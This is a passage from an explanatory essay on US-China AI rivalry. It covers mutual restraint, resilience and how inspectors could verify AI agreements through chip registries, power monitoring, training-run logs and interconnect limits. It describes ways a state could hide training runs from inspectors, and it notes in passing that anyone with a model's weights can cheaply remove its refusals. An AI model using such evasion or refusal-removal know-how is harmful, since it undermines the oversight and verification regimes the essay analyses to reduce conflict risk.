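Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with long delays while people test discoveries and build factories. No single moment would give one state complete dominance. On that basis, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium.

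Resilience fits Jervis's theory better than deterrence by sabotage does. A country with secure networks, backup power and spare computing capacity can survive a surprise, so it can wait before reacting to a rival whose intentions are unclear. Most of these measures protect the country without threatening others.

Protecting the AI industry itself is more ambiguous. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it so that no one can destroy it in a first strike. These measures would make chips harder to count, and to Hendrycks and colleagues they would look like preparation for a bid for domination. Mazarr's plan is therefore safest if he is right that change will be gradual, because if one side suddenly pulled ahead, its dispersed and hardened computers would be much harder to disable.

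*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems with promises of restraint if the United States gains a decisive advantage. The first, the power shift problem, is that a state that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face almost none once it is overwhelmingly powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that power may change what leaders want, or bring different leaders to office, so even sincere promises are poor evidence of later conduct.

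These problems are less serious if the rival is uncertain about the threat. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then use it to threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 6 percent, and measures that halved the last figure would cut the combined risk to 3 percent. If China were certain that AI can provide a decisive advantage and that the United States will get it first, the same measures would still leave a 20 percent risk. Reassurance is therefore easiest while a decisive advantage still seems unlikely.

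Patell and Guest suggest, among other steps, giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave. A model that refused to help attack another state would strongly reassure other states, but developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply remove its refusals. Patell and Guest conclude no single measure would be enough, though several together might be.

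### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements begin with computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a system in which states declare who owns large numbers of AI chips and what the chips are doing. The declarations would cover model weights, data, training code and some intermediate results. Inspectors would check that the declarations were correct and complete.

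Checking that a state recorded a declared training run correctly is easier than checking that it declared every run. Inspectors could choose parts of the declared run at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If 5 percent of the record were false, checking 60 randomly chosen parts would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false part. But even a perfect record of one run would not show whether the state had left another undeclared.

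| What inspectors want to know | Possible evidence | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has | Factory and shipping records, a chip registry, site visits | Whether it has smuggled or secretly made others |
| How much power a site uses | Satellite images, heat sensors, electricity records | What the computers are doing |
| How large a declared training run was | Logs and repeated calculations | Whether there were other runs |
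| Whether a site trains models or only runs finished ones | Records of chip use and of traffic between chips | Whether the operator has disguised the work |

Small gaps in the chip count could matter. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors cannot account for 2 percent, or 20,000. If a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, the missing chips could complete it in 15 months. If better algorithms later cut the required computing by two-thirds, the same chips could finish in five. The two governments would have to lower the limit to keep the same protection, which would bring many more ordinary projects under inspection.

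*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why telling training from other work is also difficult. A state could divide a large training run among several innocent-looking data centers, or disguise it as the ordinary running of finished models. One promising response is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, because large training runs need very fast connections and finished models can run on slower ones. Such a limit could probably use existing technology and would be harder to get around than some other measures. But it has many drawbacks, and it depends on developers continuing to train models much as they do now. Daley adds that models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more computing power to answer a question.

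The inspected state would worry about what else these records revealed. According to Daley, even summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what information left the building. Researchers have shown a way to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this falls well short of doing so for a whole system facing a hostile government.

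Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do some of the inspecting by examining a project's code on site and reporting only whether the project was creating a dangerous new model. This would be a form of structured transparency. Special hardware might instead prevent chips from doing forbidden work, but Patell and Guest note that the technology could take several more years to develop.

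Even if all these methods worked, inspectors would still be unable to learn some important facts. They could tell from logs that a model trained for three months, but not why its owner wanted it. They might never learn of an algorithm that halves the computing needed for the next model, because researchers can keep such a discovery in their heads. And a country could switch a capable model from hospital work to weapons design in minutes without changing its weights, whereas rebuilding a tank force takes years.

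Timing therefore matters more for AI than for many weapons. Daley points out that inspectors give no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model. He suggests continuous monitoring during training, with rapid inspections when something looks wrong. A looser agreement might also be easier to reach than a ban. Daley considers one under which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Both could keep building without having to prove that their purpose was peaceful.

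### The order of events

Drexler's plan requires powerful AI to produce most of its verified defenses. Until those defenses exist, a state building AI to carry out his plan would look very much like a state building it to dominate. It would buy the same chips, build the same data centers and guard its algorithms just as closely. If it finished a year before its rival and then needed two years to build the defenses, the rival would have to trust it for those two years or try to stop the project.

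The rivals would therefore have to begin with methods that do not depend on very advanced AI, such as counting chips, measuring power use and declaring large training runs. These methods could not prove that a program was defensive, but they could reduce each side's fear of a surprise. AI systems good enough to help inspect a data center might arrive well before any that could overcome nuclear deterrence, which would give governments some time to improve the inspections.

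Experts disagree about whether a longer period would help. Sarah Kreps argued in the 2025 collection that the most dangerous time is when nobody knows how close a rival is, so faster and more open progress could make war less likely. Miles Brundage replied in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. For Drexler's plan, both could be right. Governments need enough time to set up and test inspections, but the longer that takes, the longer each side has to guess what the other is building.
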